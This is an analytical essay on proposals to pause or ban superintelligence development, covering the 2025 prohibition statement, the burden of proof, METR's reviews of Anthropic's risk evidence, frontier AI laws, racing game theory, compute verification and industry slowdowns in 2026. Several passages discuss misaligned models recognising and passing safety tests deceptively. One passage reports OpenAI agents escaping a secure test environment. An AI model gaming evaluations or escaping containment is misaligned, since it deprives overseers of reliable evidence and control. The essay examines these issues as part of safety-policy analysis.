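Defenders of a pause could at least reduce the harm to those people by exempting narrow medical systems from any limit and paying for more trials, so that promising drugs are tested sooner. One per cent of American national income, the minimum Jones thinks worth spending on AI safety in most of his cases, is more than $310 billion a year, over six times the budget of the National Institutes of Health. A country that took both dangers seriously could therefore afford to spend a good part of such a sum on the people a pause would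 keep waiting.

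## 2025–2026: From a six-month pause to a ban until safety is shown

The harm a halt does to people waiting for cures depends mostly on how long it lasts. The 2023 letter called for six months. The Future of Life Institute published a new demand with no set length on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

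Training would have resumed after six months unless somebody extended the halt. The new statement would keep the prohibition in place until somebody meets both conditions, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build.

The signatories describe the demand in different ways. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed the 2023 letter, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes his remark. Either description could be right, depending on how hard the conditions are to meet.

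More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the statement when The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatures. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Pope's adviser on AI. The statement is one sentence long, which makes it easier for people who agree on very little else to sign.

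The statement covers much less than the letter did. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and it wants developers to keep making controllable tools for health, energy and education. Most of the medical benefits AI has brought so far would remain under such a ban. But developers don't know before a training run whether the resulting system will meet that definition. Enforcers would have to set a lower limit, on either computing power or tested abilities, and the signatories named neither. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy.

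Another difficulty is who would do the research. A scientific consensus needs evidence, and some of it may come only from building systems close to the prohibited kind. Letting one supervised laboratory build them would give it enormous power, but if governments let nobody build them, the consensus may never come.

The institute published a poll to show that the public agreed with it. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% must include people who would be content with modest rules and people with no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of opposition,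 and it is still a clear majority.

The condition about public buy-in has no role in Jonas's argument, because he holds that no majority can permit a gamble with humanity. It fits Häggström's argument for democratic consent better.

### What the signatories would accept as proof

Bengio wants scientists to find designs for AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if someone tries to misuse it. No useful system could meet that standard if it is taken literally, because an AI system that knows chemistry can help a poisoner, just as a chemistry textbook can. Russell's requirement of "adequate safety measures" is far easier to meet. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, nobody could ever show that it is controllable. Russell therefore seems to have endorsed something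 like a licensing system, while Fry seems to have endorsed a permanent ban.

The wording also requires scientists to agree that development *will* be done safely, which is partly a forecast about companies and governments. A reliable alignment method would not meet this condition by itself, because competitors of the laboratory that discovered it might skip it to save money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month before the statement. They mean superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, a qualification that Yudkowsky had made in 2023 but that the title omits. A halt could therefore end when people understood what they were building well enough to choose its aims, instead of training a network and finding out afterwards what it does.

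Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect testing to provide that understanding. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and must then rely on what they learned when they build the first one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair by hand after launch. Engineers still lose probes, although they understand rockets far better than anyone understands neural networks.

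The book gives no date or test for ending the halt. One way of ending it that the book favours is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent, until somebody is clever enough to solve alignment. Jonas would probably have objected, since he wanted his imperative to restrain the genetic alteration of human beings, among other things. His argument can support the halt, but anyone who relies on it will have trouble justifying this way of ending it.

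### How much proof anyone could have

Jonas's ban already puts the burden of proof on whoever acts. If nobody may stake humanity's existence, anyone who wants to pursue a dangerous venture must show that they aren't staking it. But Jonas requires the danger to be well grounded, so critics must first show that it is.

The precautionary principle usually works in the same two stages. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, explains that the principle applies only if an activity threatens serious damage and people know enough about the threat to justify a precaution. It doubts that AI meets the second requirement, because experts disagree so strongly, and concludes that the principle is probably of little help. This seems too strict. Precaution is meant for cases in which experts disagree, so disagreement alone can't rule it out.

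The same disagreement counts against developers under the 2025 statement. Whichever side has to produce a consensus will lose while experts are divided, so people who argue about the burden of proof are often arguing about the whole policy.

Jonas never says how sure people must be that a danger has gone. Certainty is out of the question for any technology. A more promising idea is to ask for a risk below some figure and test whether a system meets it. If a system gets through n independent trials without a catastrophic failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its chance of failing in each trial is below about

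3 / n

To show that the chance of failure is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a single failure. The trials must also resemble real use. A realistic trial of the danger that matters most here would give the system an opportunity to take control, which nobody should offer it. Trials in a sealed laboratory are safer, but the system may behave well because it detects that it is in one.

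Aircraft manufacturers can meet a very demanding safety standard without certainty or endless trials. Regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A single prototype would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to confirm this. Manufacturers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how the failures might combine. They can do this because they know what each part is for. Nobody can list the parts of a neural network and what each one does, let alone say how often each one fails.

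Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is advanced enough for anyone to verify safety. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

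Researchers might get better evidence of safety by learning to read a network's aims from its internal workings, or by finding a design whose limits they could prove mathematically. Such a proof would hold only under its assumptions, and someone would still have to check that those assumptions are true outside the laboratory. None of this is impossible, so a ban that lasts until there is strong evidence of safety need not be permanent, whereas one that lasts until there is no risk at all would be.

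Someone who wants a permanent ban should say so and defend the consequences, including the deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented. Jonas could defend such a ban because he thought people can live without the greatest good. Bengio presents his condition as a way to advance safely towards superintelligence, so he can't take that position and needs a condition that somebody could meet. It would state how much risk people will tolerate and what kinds of evidence count, and someone other than the developer would judge whether it had been met.

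### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the closest any developer has come to proving its models safe. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. The main ones are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. The report also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of what went wrong, and it concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company had called the risk "very low" half a year earlier.

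METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

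A model can cause this kind of catastrophe only if it is able to and would use the ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause one, and a 20% chance that it would if it could. The risk is then

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

or 0.2%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able and its aims are no worse, the risk is

0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

or 10%. The risk has grown fiftyfold although alignment has stayed the same. Evidence that today's models are too weak is therefore a good reason to leave them in use, but it says very little in favour of training stronger ones. Developers of those will need good evidence about aims or safeguards, which is the part that the METR reviewers found inadequate.

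Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar distinction between present and future models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

Several pieces of evidence about a model's aims may also be worth less than they appear. If you think there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and it passes a test that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 2.4%. If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, your estimate should fall to about 0.25%. But if a misaligned model passed the first test by recognising it as a test, it will probably recognise the second one too, and your estimate should stay near 2.4%. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models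 may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR has encountered this pattern more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and accepted the conclusion but not the argument. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed about the risk because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

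By November that reassurance was weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blog post on the August report adds that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated. Models now score too well on them for the results to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

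Anthropic also controlled the evidence in the October review. The reviewers worked only from its internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would suppose. METR had much more access for the November review. Still, under any serious ban, a company that has to provide evidence of safety shouldn't be able to decide what the people judging that evidence may see or publish.

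### Whether international law already requires precaution

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, three law professors in Hong Kong argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle rather than on Jonas. Governments first wrote the principle into treaties on issues such as the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity, and later agreements extended it beyond the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The professors conclude that it has become a general principle that covers AI, even though scientists disagree about whether AI poses a risk of extinction at all.

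The professors then turn to human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats. The professors argue that, under the precautionary principle, a government that can foresee that AI might kill everyone must act even if nobody has proved the danger.

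The professors report several doubts about the first part. In a 2006 ruling on Europe's treatment of genetically modified products, a World Trade Organization panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards recognising it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Some scholars accept it only for the environment.

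They also ask whether the principle requires governments to act or only justifies them if they do. The Rio wording supports the weaker reading, since a government can still decline to act because of the cost. The right to life turns this permission into a duty, so the argument depends on judges accepting extinction by AI as foreseeable, which again raises the dispute over whether the danger is well grounded. Many experts think extinction is foreseeable, but an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, told California's legislators that such scenarios were "speculative fiction".

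Even if the professors' argument succeeds completely, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which a government could claim to have met with audits and safety tests. To justify a pause, someone would also have to show that no milder measure would protect people enough.

The professors compare four outcomes, according to whether people control a powerful AI system and whether its aims are aligned with theirs. The worst is a misaligned system beyond control. Of the two middle cases, they somewhat prefer an aligned system that nobody controls to a misaligned one that people can correct, although they admit that the uncontrolled system would strip humanity of much of its agency. Jonas would probably reverse that preference, because people who can still correct a bad system remain responsible for their future, while people in the care of a benevolent one may no longer be leading genuine human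 lives. The words "safely and controllably" in the 2025 statement exclude both cases.

### What the laws of 2026 demand

None of the four best-known laws on frontier AI makes developers prove that a model is safe before they train it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supervising training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that they will pass this threshold, but they don't have to wait for permission. They must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal only after finding substantiated grounds for concern, so the burden of proof is then on the regulator.

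The Hong Kong professors complain that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction, though it requires that people be able to switch certain systems off. This criticism is fair to the Act's main provisions, but the preamble mentions problems of control and alignment, and the code of practice that many developers follow to comply with the Act includes loss of control among the risks they must assess.

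California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish staff who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws let developers decide what level of safety to commit to in their frameworks.

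Illinois goes further with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outsider will look at the evidence, but an annual audit may come after a model has finished training, and a company doesn't need the auditor's approval to start training.

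Legislators have tried to require more. California's SB 1047 would have made developers prepare a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training began. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar bar on release, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. Neither bill required a scientific consensus or anything like the proof that Jonas's ban implies.

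Rules about release would also come too late to address some of the danger. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to arise from use of its models inside the company, which can begin before release, than from customers' use. California requires developers to report on risks from internal use. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws contains no binding provisions on internal use.

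Calvin's other complaint is about Anthropic's voluntary promise in 2023 to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, which was a small conditional ban. Calvin says that in the latest version of its policy, Anthropic gave up its commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a company can't foresee every situation, but developers will want flexibility most when the evidence is against them.

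Amodei's broader defence is that a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. Soares questions this kind of reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), asking whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He admits that he has no confident answer. Being safer than a competitor is a much lower standard than being safe, and meeting it does not exempt a company from Jonas's ban. But if its competitors will go ahead regardless, a careful company might claim to be choosing the smaller of two risks, as people would with the asteroid. That claim depends on whether anyone could stop the competitors as well.

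## 2023–2026: Whether a pause can hold among competitors

If one company stops training and its rivals carry on, they may overtake it within months. Someone still builds the dangerous models, perhaps people who care less about safety, and the company that stopped has less say in how they do it. The same objection to pausing applies to countries. Someone who raises it can still accept Jonas's rule that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Every company and country could agree with that rule and still break it because the others do.

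### How rivalry wears down caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a caution level, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

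A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anybody is, itself included. Each team's best choice, given that the others reason in the same way, is then

s = μ / (n × e)

or full caution if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a caution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Enmity matters as much as the number of rivals. If two teams mind losing only half as much, both choose full caution and the danger disappears.

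More surprisingly, the teams are safer when they know less about skill. With μ and e still at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everybody knows everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the last column, the runner-up knows it is behind and takes no precautions. The leader then sets its caution equal to its lead, because with any more it would lose. A lead of 0.1 therefore means a caution of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. The average lead between two teams is one third, so the average risk is 67%.

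Knowing a rival's skill is dangerous in this model, which could be an argument for keeping test scores secret. But the model's teams cannot see one another's caution or make a deal about it. If real companies could check how careful their rivals were, they could agree to be equally careful. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, and calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

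### When racing pays

Nobody in that model can stop. To see whether a pause would last, suppose that two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each choose between pausing and racing. The figures show how good the result is for each side:

| | Your rival pauses | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 3 each | You get 0, your rival gets 4 |
| **You race** | You get 4, your rival gets 0 | 1 each |

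Suppose that if your rival pauses, you get 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1 each when you could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions and promises don't help, because each side still does better by racing.

Now suppose both sides fear that the winner may lose control of what it builds. If you think there is a 50% chance of this and count a catastrophe as 0, winning alone is worth only half of 4:

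| | Your rival pauses | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 3 each | You get 0, your rival gets 2 |
| **You race** | You get 2, your rival gets 0 | 1 each |

If your rival pauses, you now prefer to pause too, so a mutual pause can last without enforcement. This holds once each side puts the risk above 25%, because the expected payoff from racing alone then drops below 4 × 0.75 = 3, the payoff from a mutual pause. Mutual racing is also stable, because if your rival races, you still get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing.

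Which of the two happens depends on trust. If you think your rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to you and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above 50%. Two governments that were both terrified of AI could therefore keep racing because each doubted that the other would pause. If fear also lowers the value of mutual racing from 1 to 0.5, as it probably should, the threshold falls to about 33%.

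A pause won't hold if only one side fears losing control of AI. If your rival still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, it will race whatever you do, and you will then race too. Leaders who can picture losing control have less reason to cheat, which gives the heuristics of fear a use that Jonas didn't discuss, but leaders in both the United States and China would have to learn this fear.

Inspectors can help even where fear is lacking. Go back to the first table and suppose that a cheat has a chance q of getting caught in time, after which both sides race. Cheating is then worth

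4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

which is less than 3 once q is above one third. Inspectors who missed more than half of all cheats could still make a pause stable on these figures. The required chance rises with the prize. If winning alone were worth 21, they would have to catch more than 90%.

### Whether there is a race to win

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people accept the first table too readily. In her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, she complains that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without looking into it. She lists technologies that societies have held back despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators, for example, kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people for about three decades.

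She also questions whether AI is an arms race at all, because the winner of an arms race gains something. A country that believes the first superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, including the winner, has no reason to hurry merely because its rival does.

Grace's examples show that restraint is common, but in most of them nobody could gain power over a rival by cheating. A country that bans genetically modified maize loses some income but remains safe from its neighbours. Biological weapons are a closer and less encouraging comparison. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

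Her point about the prize is stronger, and other critics have since made similar ones. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of. It isn't obvious how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, minerals and allies also matter. If AI becomes so powerful that none of these matter, Bauschard doubts that the United States would still control it. Someone who accepts both of Amodei's warnings, about China and about losing control, should value winning at less than 4.

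Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The method seems suited to inexpensive improvements such as better tests, but it is hard to imagine enough engineers turning down jobs to make a company give up its next model.

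### Jonas on tyranny and the noble lie

Jonas asked what kind of government could make people hold back, though he did not write about races between states in this way. He thought the duty to hold back came from power. Kant had argued that you can do something because you ought to. *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) quotes Jonas's reversal, that you ought because you can, since your enormous power is already at work. This power is collective, so the duty falls mainly on governments and other large organisations.

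Jonas doubted that democracies would carry it out. As Dinneen explains, Jonas thought the liberal state had become a device for keeping people safe and otherwise leaving them alone, and that it emphasized rights far more than duties. He did not expect people in rich countries to willingly give up their comforts for later generations or poorer nations. Communist governments seemed to him better at inspiring sacrifice, so he considered whether a sober Marxism, without the promise of utopia, might cope better with an ecological crisis. He wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

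Jonas also considered deception. He thought leaders might have to use fear while appearing to offer hope, and that if the truth was too hard to bear, a good lie would have to do. He then wondered whether this underestimated people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire", he wrote on page 151, and he called this the better hope.

Critics have called this eco-authoritarianism. Dinneen reports that the political theorist Kerry Whiteside accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. The philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory, because responsibility has to come from freedom. Dinneen defends Jonas, reading these passages as warnings and pointing out that Jonas spent ten pages on the difficulties of actual communist states. Jonas summed up his position as "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

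The defence supports Jonas's intentions better than his judgement. He did prefer freedom, but his second clause does endorse force, and the threat of force would frighten no one if nobody would carry it out. Even Dinneen asks whether history offers a single example of a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny. The Soviet Union drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton, which gives little reason to think that unfree governments look after the future.

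Furnari's objection is more damaging because it follows from Jonas's own ideas. If a genuine human life requires people to answer for what they do, those who make sacrifices because their leaders deceived them aren't living one. Deceiving people to win support for an AI ban would also be self-defeating. Under the 2025 statement, lifting the prohibition depends on scientific consensus and public support, and officials who had exaggerated the danger to start a ban could hardly expect people to believe them about when to end it.

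Coronel Tarancón describes a dilemma in which voters won't tolerate the measures that an ecological crisis requires, and he looks for a solution that avoids both tyranny and lies. He argues that a realistic scientific picture of the catastrophe can persuade people to accept those measures as the lesser evil. He distinguishes the rational fear this picture produces from a paranoid fear that helps authoritarians. The argument is persuasive for the climate, where scientists broadly agree, but weaker for AI, because experts still disagree about whether the catastrophe is a serious possibility.

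A worldwide halt to training would, however, affect ordinary people much less than Jonas's austerity. He wanted to limit consumption and population growth, which would change how everybody lives. A halt would mostly affect AI companies, chipmakers and the owners of large data centres, and the Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that most Americans would support one until superintelligence is safe. A democracy could impose a halt through ordinary legislation. Even if Jonas was right to despair of voters, his remedy of a wise tyrant wouldn't solve the problem here, because a tyrant in Washington would still face a rival in Beijing.

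No common government can compel states to keep an agreement to pause. Yudkowsky proposes to enforce one by bombing data centres that break it. States could also use milder means, such as cutting off a cheating state's supply of chips or resuming their own training. These measures can fail, but they don't require a world government, and if the inspectors are good enough, the threat to resume training may be enough to deter cheating.

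### A duty nobody can fulfil alone

Most philosophers accept that people can't have a duty to do the impossible. No single company can stop the development of superintelligence, and perhaps no single country can, so a company might say that Jonas's duty doesn't bind it.

Suppose a beam has fallen on a man and it takes two people to lift it. You are there with a stranger who refuses to help. You have no duty to lift the beam, because you can't do it alone. But you should still ask the stranger again, look for someone else and stay ready to lift. You certainly shouldn't add your own weight to the beam on the grounds that the man is trapped anyway.

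By analogy, a company that can't bring about a halt should say publicly that it would stop if its rivals did, let outsiders check its work, and support laws that would bind it and everyone else. Amodei has done much of this. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and in November he proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. But he doesn't say it would stop if its rivals did, and he still considers a pause undesirable.

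A company that keeps training frontier models adds to the danger if its work speeds up its rivals or makes disaster more likely. A careful company can reply that it makes disaster less likely, because a careless company would lead if it stopped. That may be true, but every company can make the same claim, and they can't all be more careful than the rest, so the claim deserves belief only if outsiders can confirm it.

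Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a plan that fits this view of the duty quite well. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In terms of the second table, the initial pause is meant to raise China's confidence above 50%. Jonas's rule clearly supports the pause and the negotiation. Resuming is harder to justify, and would require showing that a Chinese victory was the greater danger to humanity.

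### Counting chips

Researchers have already drafted agreements for such a negotiation. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

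Because the parties won't trust one another, most of the proposal deals with checking. Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, and keep it where inspectors can watch it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed a group of 16 would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years, to reach the limit. Someone could hide a few such groups in cellars without achieving much.

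Satellites can spot the largest data centres, but they would probably miss a moderate violation. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year needs only about 3,200 H100s at full speed, which would use four or five megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are before anyone hides them. This is feasible for new chips because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are a bigger problem, and so are those China makes itself, since foreign inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories.

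In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip is doing, which its location doesn't reveal. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the numbers in the network it was training. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat a few short stretches of it. If their results didn't match the stored fingerprints, the record would be false. A few stretches would be enough because the owner couldn't know which ones the inspectors would pick.

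Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, interviews, and protection for whistleblowers. Combining layers can make up for the weakness of each. If six independent checks each had a 10% chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch one about 47% of the time, above the one third that the first payoff table requires. But the checks may not be independent, because a government able to evade one might evade several. Much of the equipment also still has to be built and tested.

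The draft agreement would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. This ban is the hardest part to enforce and to defend. A new training method may start as a few lines of mathematics in someone's notebook. In his 1976 article, Jonas accepted controls on experiments but defended the freedom to think and to share findings. A ban on publishing an algorithm comes very close to restricting thought. Its defenders could rightly say that an algorithm is partly a tool, but searching for forbidden ideas would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

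### A delay, a lawsuit and an accord

No government has adopted anything like this. The steps taken in the autumn of 2026 were smaller and mostly voluntary. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California six days later. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that an agreement to improve more slowly gives customers less for their money.

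Competition law exists partly to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who agree to hold back usually do so at their customers' expense, so the law stops them from making or enforcing such agreements. An agreement to pause AI development might benefit customers, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but a court may find it hard to weigh that benefit against the effect on subscription prices. The plaintiffs will also have to prove that there was an agreement, and similar statements by four executives on the same day don't necessarily amount to one.

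Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the American government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting the work. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-making companies governed its safety. So the suit threatens a slowdown companies arrange among themselves much more than one legislators impose on all of them.

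Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives other reasons to prefer legislators. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A leader has an obvious interest in freezing the race then, so Amodei shouldn't set the terms. That interest doesn't make his proposal wrong, and in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors the leader is also the team best able to be cautious.

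At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Audits could help the companies see how careful their rivals are. But the accord would matter most when staying in becomes expensive, and because it is voluntary, a company can leave at that point.

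Companies have also paused briefly on their own. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, did not follow any incident. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company had decided its next model needed better alignment and protection against theft, so it delayed the main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

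This could be true even if Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so Anthropic may lose customers. But the delay does little to postpone the danger because the company's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The delay is therefore a mildly encouraging response to the objection about rivals, since a company in a close race accepted a real disadvantage without a promise from anyone else. It doesn't show that a company would accept a delay long enough to postpone the danger substantially.

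Waiting periods look more useful. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Lifland's model suggests that if companies did this for every improvement from January 2027, it would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which by the same estimate would delay those milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. A short wait at every step does more than a single longer delay because it slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

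Even these gains are small compared with the time Lifland thinks people need. Amodei seems to believe that a slowdown within democratic countries could make the risk very small. Lifland expects that making it that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, the United States can't slow down for long enough by relying on its lead alone, and needs an agreement.

### What China might accept

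China's first official reaction was cool. Asked about the calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the remark mainly as a reply to another part of Amodei's essay, where he urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

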